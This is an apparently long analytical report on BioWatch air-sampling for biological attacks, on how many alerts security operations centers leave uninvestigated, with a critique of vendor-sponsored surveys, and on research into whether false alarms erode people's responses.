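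However, some BARs are more likely than others to indicate an attack. The anthrax tests never produced a BAR from 2003 through 2014, so an anthrax BAR would be a far stronger sign of an attack than another tularemia BAR. The National Academies noted that officials might respond to it differently. Strong signals from several collectors, or a warning from an intelligence agency, would also raise the odds that a BAR indicated an attack. CDC's scientists took their position before BioWatch introduced the tests that seem to have stopped the false alarms. If false alarms have stayed rare, a BAR would now be stronger evidence of an attack.

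Officials can also respond to an alarm without handing out drugs. They can collect more samples, prepare distribution sites and ask doctors to look for early cases. These steps would save time if patients then appeared. The National Academies concluded that hesitation reduces the value of an alarm but does not necessarily eliminate it.

Exercises between 2015 and 2018 exposed gaps in readiness for even a limited response. According to DHS OIG, some laboratories had no backup staff, and organizers left important officials out of the meetings held to declare a BAR. Some state and local officials did not know how to warn the public or hesitated to do so. BioWatch stopped running regular full-scale exercises in 2018, after its new parent office told it to leave them to local jurisdictions. The office later promised the inspector general a full-scale exercise in February 2021 and a five-year schedule.

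### Medicine in time

Getting a BAR takes 12 to 36 hours, and more delays follow. GAO describes a local conference call, a national call an hour or two later, further laboratory work, and possibly an attempt to grow the germs to find out whether they are alive and which antibiotics kill them. Officials must then work out who was exposed, choose distribution sites, move drugs from the stockpile, and get them to people. DHS has little control over most of these steps.

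Distributing drugs quickly can matter more than detecting an attack quickly. GAO cites L. M. Wein and D. L. Craft's 2005 model of an anthrax attack, in which more people died when detection took two days and drug distribution took ten than when detection took five days and distribution took two. A city that funded faster detection by cutting its capacity to distribute drugs could therefore have more deaths.

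The benefit also depends on the disease. The National Academies had the most confidence in BioWatch for a massive release of anthrax. The spores survive well in air, antibiotics can prevent illness in people who have inhaled them, and treatment is much less effective once symptoms begin. The Academies had much less evidence for the other agents. GAO reports that, in Sandia's modeling, illnesses that take more than seven days to cause symptoms had similar outcomes whether detection took 4 hours or 36. Sandia also assumed in many of its estimates of lives saved that BioWatch had detected the attack, so those estimates leave out the chance that it would not.

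The value of a BioWatch alarm depends on how much sooner it lets officials act than a doctor's diagnosis would. Doctors cannot recognize an attack until someone falls ill, which takes hours to weeks for most infections, so a working air detector can detect it earlier. Suppose doctors would identify an anthrax attack four days after the release and a BAR would arrive after 36 hours. The alarm would let officials begin treatment up to two and a half days earlier. If they waited for a confirmed patient before acting, they would lose most of that time.

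Doctors can notice an outbreak in any town, whether people caught the germs from air, food or water, and even if BioWatch does not test for those germs. They also detect natural epidemics, so disease surveillance is useful every year. A National Academies committee suggested ways to make it faster, such as electronic reporting, software to help doctors recognize rare diseases, and more laboratory capacity to link patients infected by the same strain. The committee judged doctors and BioWatch to be complementary, because an air detector might give an earlier warning and doctors could confirm the warning or notice an outbreak the detector missed. It could not say which would save more lives per dollar, because it lacked data on the cost and effectiveness of disease surveillance and based much of its comparison on expert opinion.

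### The case for keeping BioWatch

The strongest argument for BioWatch is that a biological attack might go unnoticed until people sought medical care, when the best period for treatment might have passed. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) explains that an attacker could release germs with no explosion, visible cloud or immediate illness. Early antibiotics make such a difference with anthrax that even an unreliable warning could save a great many people.

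Whether that justifies the cost depends on how often attacks occur and how many lives earlier treatment would save, and nobody knows either number. BioWatch had a budget of nearly $87 million in fiscal year 2015 and an average of $76 million a year from 2018 to 2020. The Los Angeles Times put total spending at $1.6 billion by 2019. At $80 million a year and one attack per century, the country would spend $8 billion per attack. With the assumed 6% chance of success from the table, that is about $133 billion for each attack in which the alarm led to earlier treatment. If earlier treatment then saved 10,000 lives, each life saved would cost about $13 million. With an attack every decade, that would fall to $1.3 million, but with one attack per century and only 1,000 lives saved, it would rise to $133 million. BioWatch could therefore be worth far more or far less than it costs, depending on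 which reasonable guesses are used. These figures also leave out the cost of false alarms and the expenses that, according to the National Academies, local governments covered without reimbursement.

BioWatch is also useful when there is no attack, because its coordinators help local agencies plan, train and rehearse. DHS argues that this work prepares the agencies for other emergencies too. The National Academies observed that even the false alarms had served as unplanned tests of local procedures. But Congress could pay for exercises without paying for air collectors. Having the collectors also doesn't guarantee that the exercises happen, since BioWatch kept sampling the air after it stopped running full-scale exercises in 2018.

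Mauroni (2026) argues in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* that nobody wanted to be blamed for closing a flawed program that might still identify an attack on a major city. An official who closed BioWatch a year before an attack would have to defend that choice for life, while renewing a doubtful program would bring little more than another critical audit. Fear of blame helps explain why BioWatch has lasted, but it is not evidence for or against the collectors' ability to save lives.

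Former leaders have been freer to criticize BioWatch. At a conference in November 2018, Tom Ridge, who oversaw its installation as the first secretary of homeland security, said that "none of us really believe" in it. Former senators Tom Daschle, whose office received one of the 2001 anthrax letters, and Joe Lieberman also said it had disappointed them.

### Gen-3 and BD21

DHS has tried several times to replace BioWatch with something faster. In 2003 it began work on automated detectors that became known as Generation 3, or Gen-3. Each detector would have sampled the air, tested it itself every four to six hours and sent the result to health officials over a network, so nobody would have had to collect filters by hand.

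The expected savings from Gen-3 did not materialize. In 2007 a DHS undersecretary told Congress that it would probably be four times cheaper to operate than the existing system. By 2012 GAO was reporting an estimate of about four times the existing cost, and the Los Angeles Times gave a figure of $3.1 billion for the first five years. The National Academies had earlier estimated that buying and running Gen-3 would cost $200 million a year over ten years, compared with $80 million a year for the existing system.

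DHS tested two candidate devices for Gen-3 in 2010 and 2011. One failed to meet requirements and did not complete the tests. The Los Angeles Times reported that prototypes were neither durable nor sensitive enough to detect an attack reliably. DHS canceled Gen-3 in April 2014, after comparing alternatives and concluding that its advantages did not justify the cost.

Gen-3 devices would have saved up to 30 hours, but officials who wanted a confirmed patient before acting would still have waited for one. Testing every four to six hours would also have meant four to six times as many tests per collector, and proportionally more false alarms unless the false-alarm rate per test fell. Fear of needless disruption had already led federal officials to give up plans to put BioWatch in airports.

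A more modest program of enhancements followed. DHS ended it in 2018, having decided that it was neither technically feasible nor affordable.

The next replacement was Biological Detection for the 21st Century, or BD21. It used trigger sensors, which shine light on airborne particles and detect the glow that biological material gives off. After a trigger, workers would check the air with handheld devices. James McDonnell, the DHS official in charge, expected a confirmed result in less than three hours and hoped to install as many as 9,000 devices by 2025. DHS installed the first in December 2018 and planned 11 more sites.

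By then DHS had a report from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, a copy of which the Los Angeles Times obtained, that described serious flaws. The sensors often could not distinguish dangerous germs from pollen or paper dust. In tests at an Army facility, they detected small particles of simulated virus in only 8 of 168 trials, just under 5%. Four of the trigger devices also failed to detect fine, unclumped anthrax spores, the kind a skilled attacker would be expected to make. A handheld check might remove some false alarms, but it could not help in the other 160 trials, because the sensor gave no signal to check. The report also recommended against the handheld devices, partly because civilian officials would still wait for a laboratory's genetic test before ordering an evacuation.

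McDonnell disagreed, at least in part, saying he would "probably" seek to close a place as busy as New York's Pennsylvania Station if a trigger and a handheld test both indicated a dangerous germ, though medicine would still have to wait for a laboratory test. Closing a station quickly could keep people out of a contaminated area, so speed would have had some value even if drugs arrived no sooner. But if each of 9,000 sensors gave just one false trigger a year, workers would have about 25 to check every day, compared with BioWatch's one alarm a month.

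The armed forces had used similar sensors for years in the Middle East and South Korea, where false alarms were common. Soldiers put on masks and protective suits when an alarm sounds and take them off if it proves false, with little disruption. Emergency workers in protective suits at a crowded stadium could cause a panic, so a false-alarm rate that an army accepts may be far too high for a city.

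GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) describes DHS's plan to use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data, to distinguish unusual readings from a site's normal background. Pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can all produce sensor readings like those of a biological agent. DHS hoped the software would reduce false alarms, but GAO considered it too early to know whether it would, because nobody had developed such a program for detecting germs in a civilian city.

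BD21 did not replace BioWatch, and no public account appears to give the date or reason for its end. In November 2021 DHS postponed the program's main decisions, and in January 2022 it was still planning to demonstrate a prototype, according to GAO's follow-up notes. Mauroni quotes a November 2026 New York Times article reporting that attempts to modernize BioWatch "have been canceled for lack of funding," but the passage does not name BD21. Mauroni also blames Congress for withholding money, and DHS for failing to make its case and for lacking the means to test what companies offered.

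### BioWatch in 2026

Workers still collect BioWatch's filters by hand every day. The program now belongs to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a part of DHS, and runs more than 600 samplers in over 30 metropolitan areas across 22 states. In July 2026 DHS invited applications for $35 million in grants for up to 40 recipients. The grants cover only part of the program's budget, paying for filter collection and, in some places, laboratory work.

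The grant notice lists nine performance measures, including the share of time collectors are running, the share of samples that arrive on schedule and the share of field workers who are trained. None measures how likely BioWatch is to detect an attack or how quickly a city could respond. That is reasonable for a contract to collect filters, but a jurisdiction could meet every target without anyone learning whether its alarms would be useful.

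Wilkinson (2026), in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*, reports that biosurveillance has become one of the three main priorities of DHS's research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate. The directorate already tests detectors in the New York subway and is considering new test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. A single box in the subway often holds about 16 technologies, according to the directorate's deputy head, Julie Brewer.

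The directorate also wants software that can detect threats that aren't on a preset list. In November 2026 it named eight finalists in a prize competition worth nearly $1 million (Newsroom America, *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists*, 2026). Contestants are designing programs to search metagenomic data, the mixed DNA sequences of everything in an environmental sample, for known and unknown biological threats. Such a program could detect threats missed by tests that cover only six agents. But it would also have to examine a huge variety of harmless microbes, many of them unfamiliar, so a search for anything unusual could produce far more false alarms than BioWatch has.

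But sequencing might make alarms easier to believe. GAO notes that it can identify an organism very specifically and could eventually indicate which antibiotics would work. Officials might then be able to rule out a harmless relative of a dangerous organism and choose a drug without waiting for a laboratory to grow the organism, though they would still have to get the drug to everyone who needed it.

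## How many alerts security operations centers ignore

No public study appears to have counted the share of alerts that security operations centers (SOCs) ignore. The widely quoted figures, such as 67%, 62% and 42%, are staff estimates from surveys, and "ignored" can mean several different things in them. The best records of real alerts include what triggered each alert but not whether anyone read it. A large center receives far more alerts than its staff have time to open, so many must go unopened. The center can still catch many of the attacks, because analysts do not pick alerts at random.

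### From detector to analyst

Alerts come from many programs, including intrusion detectors on the network, security software on employees' computers, and firewalls. These programs send their alerts and logs to a central system for security information and event management (SIEM). The SIEM applies rules that analysts wrote, many of which combine several weak signs into one stronger one. Practitioners who advised Alahmadi and colleagues call the output of a single tool an alert and the combined output of the SIEM an alarm. Surveys often don't distinguish between the two, which helps explain why reported volumes range from about a hundred a day to more than a hundred thousand.

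An analyst then triages each alert, quickly deciding whether to investigate or close it. The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed ask what the affected machine is for, whether the activity is still going on, and whether someone has recently changed the network. The alert often doesn't contain the answers. One team investigated a flood of strange traffic before learning that the network staff, who sat right next to them, had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Another team was caught out when a customer's traffic stopped on Fridays, because they didn't know that Friday was a day off in that country.

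If the alert still looks suspicious, the analyst escalates it to a more experienced colleague or another team. Companies that monitor other firms' networks usually notify the customer and let the customer respond. Their analysts tend to report doubtful alarms too, because they fear fines or looking incompetent if they fail to report a real one.

When a survey describes an alert as ignored, any of these four things may have happened:

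- Nobody opened it, so nobody knows whether it was real.
- An analyst closed it in bulk with many similar alerts, after looking at one or two of them or only at the title.
- Software suppressed it, merged it with others or dealt with it under a rule that someone had written earlier.
- An analyst opened it, judged a real threat to be harmless, and closed it.

More staff would leave fewer alerts unopened but would not stop analysts from misjudging the ones they open. A center's records can also hide the problem, since an alert closed in bulk or by mistake looks the same as one closed after a careful check. Some centers judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards closing them quickly. Crowley (2026) found in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* that the number of incidents handled was the most commonly reported performance measure for the tenth year running, used by 70% of respondents.

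Rules that filter out alerts often also act on them. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose alerts Yang and colleagues studied, an automatic system blocked the sources of 45% of alerts without involving an analyst. A survey measuring the share of alerts that went uninvestigated could count all of these, even though the center had acted on each one.

### Four years of alerts at one center

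The Illinois data cover 115.6 million alerts from one network monitoring tool between April 2018 and July 2022. The center averaged about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020, and about 24,000 a day from December 2020, after improving its rules. A surge in scanning by infected devices had also raised the earlier average. Endpoint software and other tools produced more alerts that the researchers could not obtain, so the center's total was higher.

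Benign triggers made up about half of the later period's 14.4 million alerts, but two unusual sources accounted for about three-quarters of them. Outside firms hired to test the center's defenses set off 2.7 million alerts, mostly while checking for a single software flaw in early 2022. Another 2.6 million were mainly messages that the monitoring tool had failed to record something, which are hardly detections. Without these two groups, benign triggers would make up roughly a fifth of the remaining alerts.

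The number of alerts depends on how the software counts them. The monitoring tool merges repeated scans from one source into a single alert, so an outsider who probes 200 machines produces only one. When the researchers counted a separate alert for each machine a scan had touched, the total rose from 14.4 million to 49.5 million.

The study did not record which alerts analysts opened, so it does not show what share they ignored. Of the 11 successful attacks the center discovered, it found seven through network alerts, a better result than the alert volumes suggest. In one, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, which set off a single alert on a day with 24,921. The center had previously missed similar mining by an intruder and had written a rule to catch it. On two earlier days, analysts found attacks that had produced 22 of 163,878 alerts and 18 of 124,154.

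The network monitor raised no useful alert for the other four attacks, so reading every alert would not have revealed them. They were discovered through users or other sources. In Crowley's survey, 77% of respondents said that user reports trigger a response from their SOC, almost as many as named automated SIEM alerts.

Analysts respond late to some alerts that seem to have been ignored. In the database break-in described earlier, the first alert came at 3:44 a.m., two minutes after the attacker got in, and an analyst cut off the server at 7:11 a.m. By then the server had set off 1,100 alerts, while the average machine on the network produced 0.14 in four hours. In the center's record of attacks since 2002, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m.

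Data from one center show that such volumes occur and that analysts can find a single important alert among tens of thousands, but they do not establish a typical rate for banks, hospitals or government agencies. The Illinois network is open to researchers around the world and had more than 17,000 active users, so it attracts connections that a company's firewall would block. The 11 attacks are also only those that somebody eventually noticed. Any unnoticed attack could be among the 24% of alerts the researchers could not explain, or could have raised no alert.

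### How many alerts can a team read?

If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, reading 24,000 alerts a day would take 500 people working eight-hour shifts. The Illinois center has a team of nine. After automatic blocking, it still had about 13,800 alerts a day, which would take about 290 people. If all nine did nothing but triage for eight hours a day, seven days a week, they could open 432 alerts a day, about 3% of those left after blocking. To open them all, they could spend only about 19 seconds on each.

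Ten minutes is a reasonable guess for how long it takes to examine an alert properly. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Kersten and colleagues in which four analysts took a median of ten minutes per alert. Those analysts had to think aloud, which probably slowed them down, but even at two minutes per alert, the Illinois center would need 57 people.

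A stronger objection is that analysts do not need to treat every alert as a separate case. Grouping alerts does reduce the work a great deal, but not enough for nine people to finish it. The 1,100 alerts from the hijacked database server called for one decision, and analysts can dismiss millions of alerts from hired testers with a single list of approved addresses. Counting network addresses instead of alerts accounts for this grouping. The alerts of the later period involved about 1.9 million addresses. The center blocked 720,000 of these automatically, which leaves about 2,000 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 330 hours a day, more than four times what nine people can work.

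In the cryptocurrency case, analysts would have had about a 2% chance of opening the alert that mattered if they had chosen 432 at random that day. The center's success depended on specific rules and good choices about what to read first. The share of alerts its staff opened is a poor measure of how many attacks they caught.

Vendors use the same kind of sum to sell automation. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by TandemTrace, calculates that 4,500 alerts a day would occupy nearly 94 analysts at ten minutes each. The arithmetic is right, but many organizations receive far fewer alerts. In a survey described in Kohgadai's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), the median organization gets about 100 a day. Two or three analysts could spend ten minutes on each, but the median thorough investigation in the survey took about 45 minutes, so investigating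 all 100 thoroughly would occupy nine or ten people. Whether a center must leave alerts unread depends on its size, its rules and how much work it counts as reading.

### Whose estimate was 99%?

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from an interview remark by a lead analyst at a British company that monitors clients' networks, not from a count. The analyst added that "we still have to look at them," so the figure does not describe ignored alarms.

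The researchers attributed most of the 99% to benign triggers based on comments from people at other companies. An incident responder at a Bulgarian provider said that benign triggers were very common, and a manager at another British provider gave outdated Java software as an example. Neither was explaining the lead analyst's figure, so the conclusion combines impressions from three workplaces. It is plausible, since benign triggers were the largest group of alerts in the Illinois count. But they made up about half of the alerts there, and failed attacks made up much of the rest.

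Practitioners' estimates also vary widely. In the researchers' separate survey of 20 SOC staff, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. One respondent said that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was an actual threat. Another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200, which is 25 times the first respondent's rate.

### When analysts do look

Opening an alert helps only if the analyst then judges it correctly. In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues tested this judgment with 12 full-time employees of a SOC in German-speaking Europe. They used six cases from the center's own records, two real threats and four false alarms, with sensitive details removed. Participants had 30 minutes and their usual tools, and had to say whether each case was a real threat or a false alarm and explain why.

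Participants got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83%, but only 22 of those 60 came with a correct explanation. Eleven participants recognized that a software developer's ordinary work had caused one of the alarms, but only one of them could explain why it was harmless. Others copied the system's description of the alert. Participants often complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the database of the company's machines.

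The 83% figure is less reassuring given that a participant who called every case a false alarm would have scored 67%. The two real threats are a better test. Participants identified them in 19 of 24 decisions, dismissed them in four and left one blank. If the same dismissal rate held in daily work, a center that opened every alert would still dismiss about one real threat in six.

Analysts may do better or worse than this in their daily work. The participants could not consult colleagues, as they normally would, and most said they had too little time. In both real cases, security software had already blocked the connection or quarantined the file, so a wrong dismissal would have done less harm than in a live attack. But a third of the exercise's alarms were real, far more than an analyst would expect on an ordinary shift.

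The correct answers were not always clear either. The researchers scored one alarm, about a routine Windows connection check, as false, but in a footnote they describe it as a true alarm because the machine should never have made that connection. If the footnote is right, the participants made 54 correct decisions instead of 60.

A poor explanation for closing an alert is a problem even when the decision is correct, because a supervisor who reads "looks normal" in the ticket cannot tell whether the analyst checked the machine's history or guessed. This makes mistaken dismissals hard to find later, and surveys of how many alerts go uninvestigated do not count them.

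### Where the survey figures come from

Companies that sell security products paid for most of the surveys behind the popular figures. The 67% figure comes from a survey that Vectra AI, which sells threat detection, commissioned and published as *2023 State of Threat Detection* (2023). The 62% figure comes from the company's 2024 survey, which appeared in PR Newswire's *Research reveals growing distrust for threat detection tools*. Vectra AI (2026) announced a third survey, and Techzine reported its results.

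The 42% figure comes from Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026), for which the research firm Omdia surveyed SOC professionals in summer 2025. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) and CIO Dive covered a Ponemon Institute survey commissioned by Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security teams. Prophet Security sells a similar platform. Its marketing director, Kohgadai, summarized the company's first survey in *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (2025) and its second a year later. In *Research survey reveals that SOC teams are unable to investigate 45%*, Andesite promotes a result from a survey that the analyst firm 451 Research has run since 2020.

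| Survey | Respondents | Average alerts a day | What happened to the alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI, 2023 | 2,000 analysts | 4,484 | Analysts unable to deal with them | 67% |
| Vectra AI, 2024 | SOC practitioners | 3,832 | Analysts unable to deal with them | 62% |
| Prophet Security, 2025 | 282 leaders and practitioners | 960 | Not investigated | 40% |
| Microsoft and Omdia, 2026 | 300 SOC professionals | – | Uninvestigated | 42% |
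| Vectra AI, 2026 | 1,450 practitioners and leaders | 2,992 | Unaddressed | 63% |
| Crogl and Ponemon, 2026 | 649 IT and security practitioners | 4,330 | Not investigated | 63% |
| Prophet Security, 2026 | 250 leaders and practitioners | About 1,000 | Uninvestigated | 28% |
| 451 Research, undated | Security professionals | – | Teams unable to investigate them | 45% |

The best-known figure is Vectra AI's 67%, which its report describes in two ways. The page of key findings says that 67% of alerts "are ignored," while the main text, like the key finding in another edition, says that analysts are "unable to deal with" them. The second wording suggests a lack of time rather than a choice. InfoTrust's *Vectra 2023 State of Threat Detection Report* (2023) misreports the figure, stating that "67% of SOC teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts per day," which combines two separate findings into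 one that the survey never made.

The surveys do not separate the four ways of ignoring an alert, and some answers are hard to reconcile with a strict meaning of "investigate." In the Crogl survey, an average of seven people handle 4,330 alerts a day and investigate 37% of them. Each person would therefore investigate about 229 alerts, spending about two minutes on each alert in an eight-hour shift. Respondents to Kohgadai's 2026 survey said a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. The Crogl respondents must have guessed or counted quick looks, bulk closures or automated checks as investigations.

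In Vectra's 2023 survey, respondents said that 83% of their alerts were false positives but that they could deal with only 33%. They cannot have investigated most of the alerts they called false. Either they were guessing, or they could dismiss many alerts at a glance, in which case it is misleading to say that nobody dealt with them.

The share of alerts that teams address is also strangely steady across the three Vectra surveys. Multiplying the averages suggests that a typical team dealt with about 1,460 alerts a day in 2024. By 2025 the daily volume had fallen to 2,992, so a team working at the same pace would have left about 51% unaddressed, but respondents reported 63%. The remaining alerts may have been harder, or the 2025 respondents may have worked at different kinds of companies. A cut in staff seems less likely, since Vectra AI says that many teams felt better staffed. People may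 also tend to answer "about a third" when asked how many of their alerts they handle.

The results are even harder to compare because the surveys sampled different kinds of organizations. Vectra's 2023 survey covered analysts at organizations with more than 1,000 employees, Microsoft's covered companies with more than 750, and Prophet's latest sample included many small operations. In Prophet's sample, the median share of uninvestigated alerts was 22%, but organizations that left far more uninvestigated raised the mean to 28%. Such organizations also raise the 451 Research average. If 18% of organizations leave three-quarters of their alerts unanswered and the overall average is 45%, the others average about 38%.

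Nearly all the sponsors sell products marketed as reducing the alert burden, so they had an interest in large numbers. That is a reason to distrust the surveys' framing and choice of questions, but the answers could still be accurate. Prophet, which also sells such a product, reported the lowest share. Judging by its description, the 451 Research survey was not designed for a single vendor's campaign, and its figure of 45% is in the middle of the range.

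The surveys suggest that staff at many organizations believe a substantial share of their alerts, perhaps between a quarter and two-thirds, gets no individual investigation. They also suggest that lack of time is a major reason. According to Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026), respondents to Prophet's survey blamed a shortage of time or staff. The surveys don't establish a precise share, and small changes from year to year mean very little.

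A team can also lower the share of alerts it ignores by switching off detection rules. A team that receives 100 alerts and investigates 70 ignores 30% of them. If it switches off a rule that produced 20 of the ignored alerts, it ignores only 10 of 80, or 12.5%, without investigating any more than before. In Prophet's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents said they had switched off a rule, or might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts.

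### What unread alerts cost

In Kohgadai's 2026 survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to be serious, and 34% said this had happened at least three times in a year. These percentages count organizations, so they don't show what share of ignored alerts were serious. An organization that gets 100 alerts a day and leaves 22% uninvestigated would miss about 8,000 a year. If three of those were serious, that would be about 1 in 2,700. Ignoring alerts can therefore do damage even though nearly all of them are harmless, and investigating a random sample would seldom find the serious ones.

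The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026), drawing on a vendor's analysis of 25 million alerts, reports that the average organization leaves about 54 real threats uninvestigated each year. It presents this number as 1% of the 450,000 alerts the organization receives annually, but 1% of 450,000 is 4,500. The article may have left out a step, such as first narrowing the total to low-priority alerts, but the figures as printed do not support its estimate of one missed threat a week.

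### What went wrong at Target?

As Alahmadi and colleagues recount it, the alarm that Target's security operations center in Minneapolis left unanswered in 2013 is not clearly a case of alert fatigue, though it is often presented as one. Target had installed the malware detector, a $1.6 million FireEye product, some months before the breach, and the detector rated the threat as high risk.

The first stage of triage worked, because an analyst in Bangalore had time to read the alarm and took it seriously enough to escalate it. More analysts there or a more sensitive detector would not have changed the outcome. The failure came after the escalation, but the account does not explain why staff in Minneapolis did not act.

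The Minneapolis team may have lacked capacity if it had a long queue of escalated alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been skeptical of the alarm, but the detector had been running for only months, so any distrust of it had either formed quickly or carried over from older tools. Calling it fatigue in the strict sense would require evidence that handling many alerts had worn the team down. The two teams may also have had no clear agreement about who had to respond, and how soon, once Bangalore had raised the alarm.

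Target's staff had also switched off a feature that would have deleted the malicious file automatically. Many SOCs avoid automatic deletion because a false alarm could then disrupt the business. Such caution is reasonable with a new detector, but it meant Target relied entirely on a person in Minneapolis to respond.

Poor escalation best describes where the process broke down, but the cause remains uncertain. To determine whether staff were overloaded or distrusted the alarm, an investigator would need to know whether anyone in Minneapolis opened it, how many other alarms were waiting, and what reason, if any, staff recorded for not acting on it.

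## Whether false alarms make people stop responding

Repeated false alarms make people respond less when they can't check an alarm for themselves. Among people who can, such as air traffic controllers watching a radar screen, the effect is much weaker and sometimes absent. Most of the clear evidence comes from laboratory experiments, and results from field studies conflict.

The argument that false alarms lead to missed threats has three premises:

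1. False alarms lower people's belief that the next alarm is real.
2. People who doubt an alarm are less likely to act on it, or act later.
3. Real threats therefore do harm that a prompt response would have prevented.

Many studies compare the number of false alarms with response times or deaths without measuring whether people believed the alarms. A slow response might come from distrust, but it might also come from overwork or boredom, which restoring trust would not fix.

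When most alarms are false, some distrust is justified, so the cry-wolf effect does harm only when people respond less than the chance of a real threat warrants.

### Belief and response in the laboratory

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote the first full study of the effect, *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his experiments, volunteers waited for an electric shock that the experimenter then called off. When the experimenter threatened them with another shock, they showed weaker bodily signs of fear. This suggests that a false alarm weakens belief in the next alarm. But the volunteers only had to wait, so the experiments don't show whether a less frightened person is slower to act.

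In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues measured how often people responded to alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) report in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that most participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. Only about one in ten responded to every alarm when most were real, or to none when few were.

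Probability matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes one alarm from another. If a quarter of alarms are real, someone who answers a random quarter of them will reach, on average, only a quarter of the threats. That person should answer every alarm if a missed threat does more than three times as much harm as a needless response, and otherwise none. The detector from the first section raises 1,020 alarms a day, of which 20, or about 2%, are real. A team that matched its responses to that precision would answer about 20 alarms a day and reach a real threat only once every two or three days on average.

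People can become less likely to respond to alarms they believe are unreliable, even before they have experienced a false one. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, review experiments in which researchers told people that a system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. People then followed its alarms at about those rates. Because the researchers set the belief directly, this is good evidence that people respond less when they doubt a system.

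Responses may slow abruptly rather than gradually as the share of false alarms rises. In an experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995), most people responded quickly as long as at least 39% of alarms were real, but shifted to slow responses when only 25% were.

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, who did several tasks at once, including a quality check with help from an alarm system. The researchers varied the alarm's precision from 10% to 90% by changing how common real faults were. Standing systems also have low precision mainly because real threats are rare. In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was real. When half or fewer of the alarms were real, most of the students left a significant number of alarms unanswered.

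In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against the underlying data, though checking took time from another task. Being able to check greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect. The effect stayed small when the researchers made checking more laborious, but the result depended on how many other tasks participants had to do. Low precision alone therefore doesn't determine how people respond. But a precision of 10% is far higher than that of BioWatch or many security tools, so applying these results to such systems means extrapolating a long way.

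People can also continue to distrust warnings after the warnings have become more accurate. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) ran an online experiment with members of the British public. Over ten imaginary seasons, participants decided how much to pay for protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, under which about 28% of warnings could be expected to be false, and another received exaggerated forecasts, under which about 57% could. In the tenth season, when both groups received accurate forecasts, participants who had experienced more false alarms offered less for protection after a warning.

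But the effect was small compared with that of the probability printed on the forecast. People who had experienced false alarms still paid more when the stated risk was higher.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Operators can lose trust in a detector's silence as well as in its alarms. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which means carrying on with other work while the system is quiet. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and missed events should reduce reliance.

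For *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. False alarms made the students less likely to respond to alarms and less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent. Misses had only the second effect, and they hurt overall performance less. People who had stopped trusting the alarms apparently also felt they had to check when there was no alarm.

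False alarms may do more damage than misses because they are more noticeable. But Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias*, cite evidence that false alarms can do more damage even when experimenters make both errors equally noticeable. In a simulated baggage check, they tested another explanation, that people prefer an aid that leans toward false alarms or misses as they do themselves, but participants showed no such preference.

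Other experiments don't show the same asymmetry. Neither Manzey and colleagues nor Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found any sign that false alarms affected people's trust in the system when it was silent, so it is uncertain whether false alarms are generally worse than misses. In a standing system, false alarms may still affect operators' opinion of the system more, because operators see them all the time and may never learn of a miss.

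Ignoring an unreliable alarm can also have benefits. In Wickens and Colcombe's flight simulation (*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, 2007), student pilots complied less as traffic alerts became more error-prone, but they did better at the simulated flying task. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) cites a driving study in which people who ignored an unreliable warning system suffered less when it missed a hazard. In the 2026 experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low, so something other than the number of errors must have led them to do so.

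### An experiment with intrusion alerts

Layman and Roden tested how people judge computer security alerts. They recruited 51 participants through computing mailing lists, security courses and the security office at a university in North Carolina, and had them play junior analysts. Each alert reported that someone had logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between the logins. Participants had a written guide to help them decide whether to escalate it. Each person judged 50 alerts, of which half were false for one group and 86% were false for the other.

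| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Real alerts escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalated alerts that were real, median | 80% | 33% |
| Time for all alerts, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The share of escalations that were correct fell from 80% to 33% mostly because the second group had far more false alerts to judge. The group averages imply that participants wrongly escalated about 28% of the false alerts in the first group and about 23% in the second, so the second group was no worse at recognizing harmless alerts. If it had judged alerts exactly as well as the first group, by Bayes' rule about 31% of its escalations would have been correct, which is close to the observed 33%.

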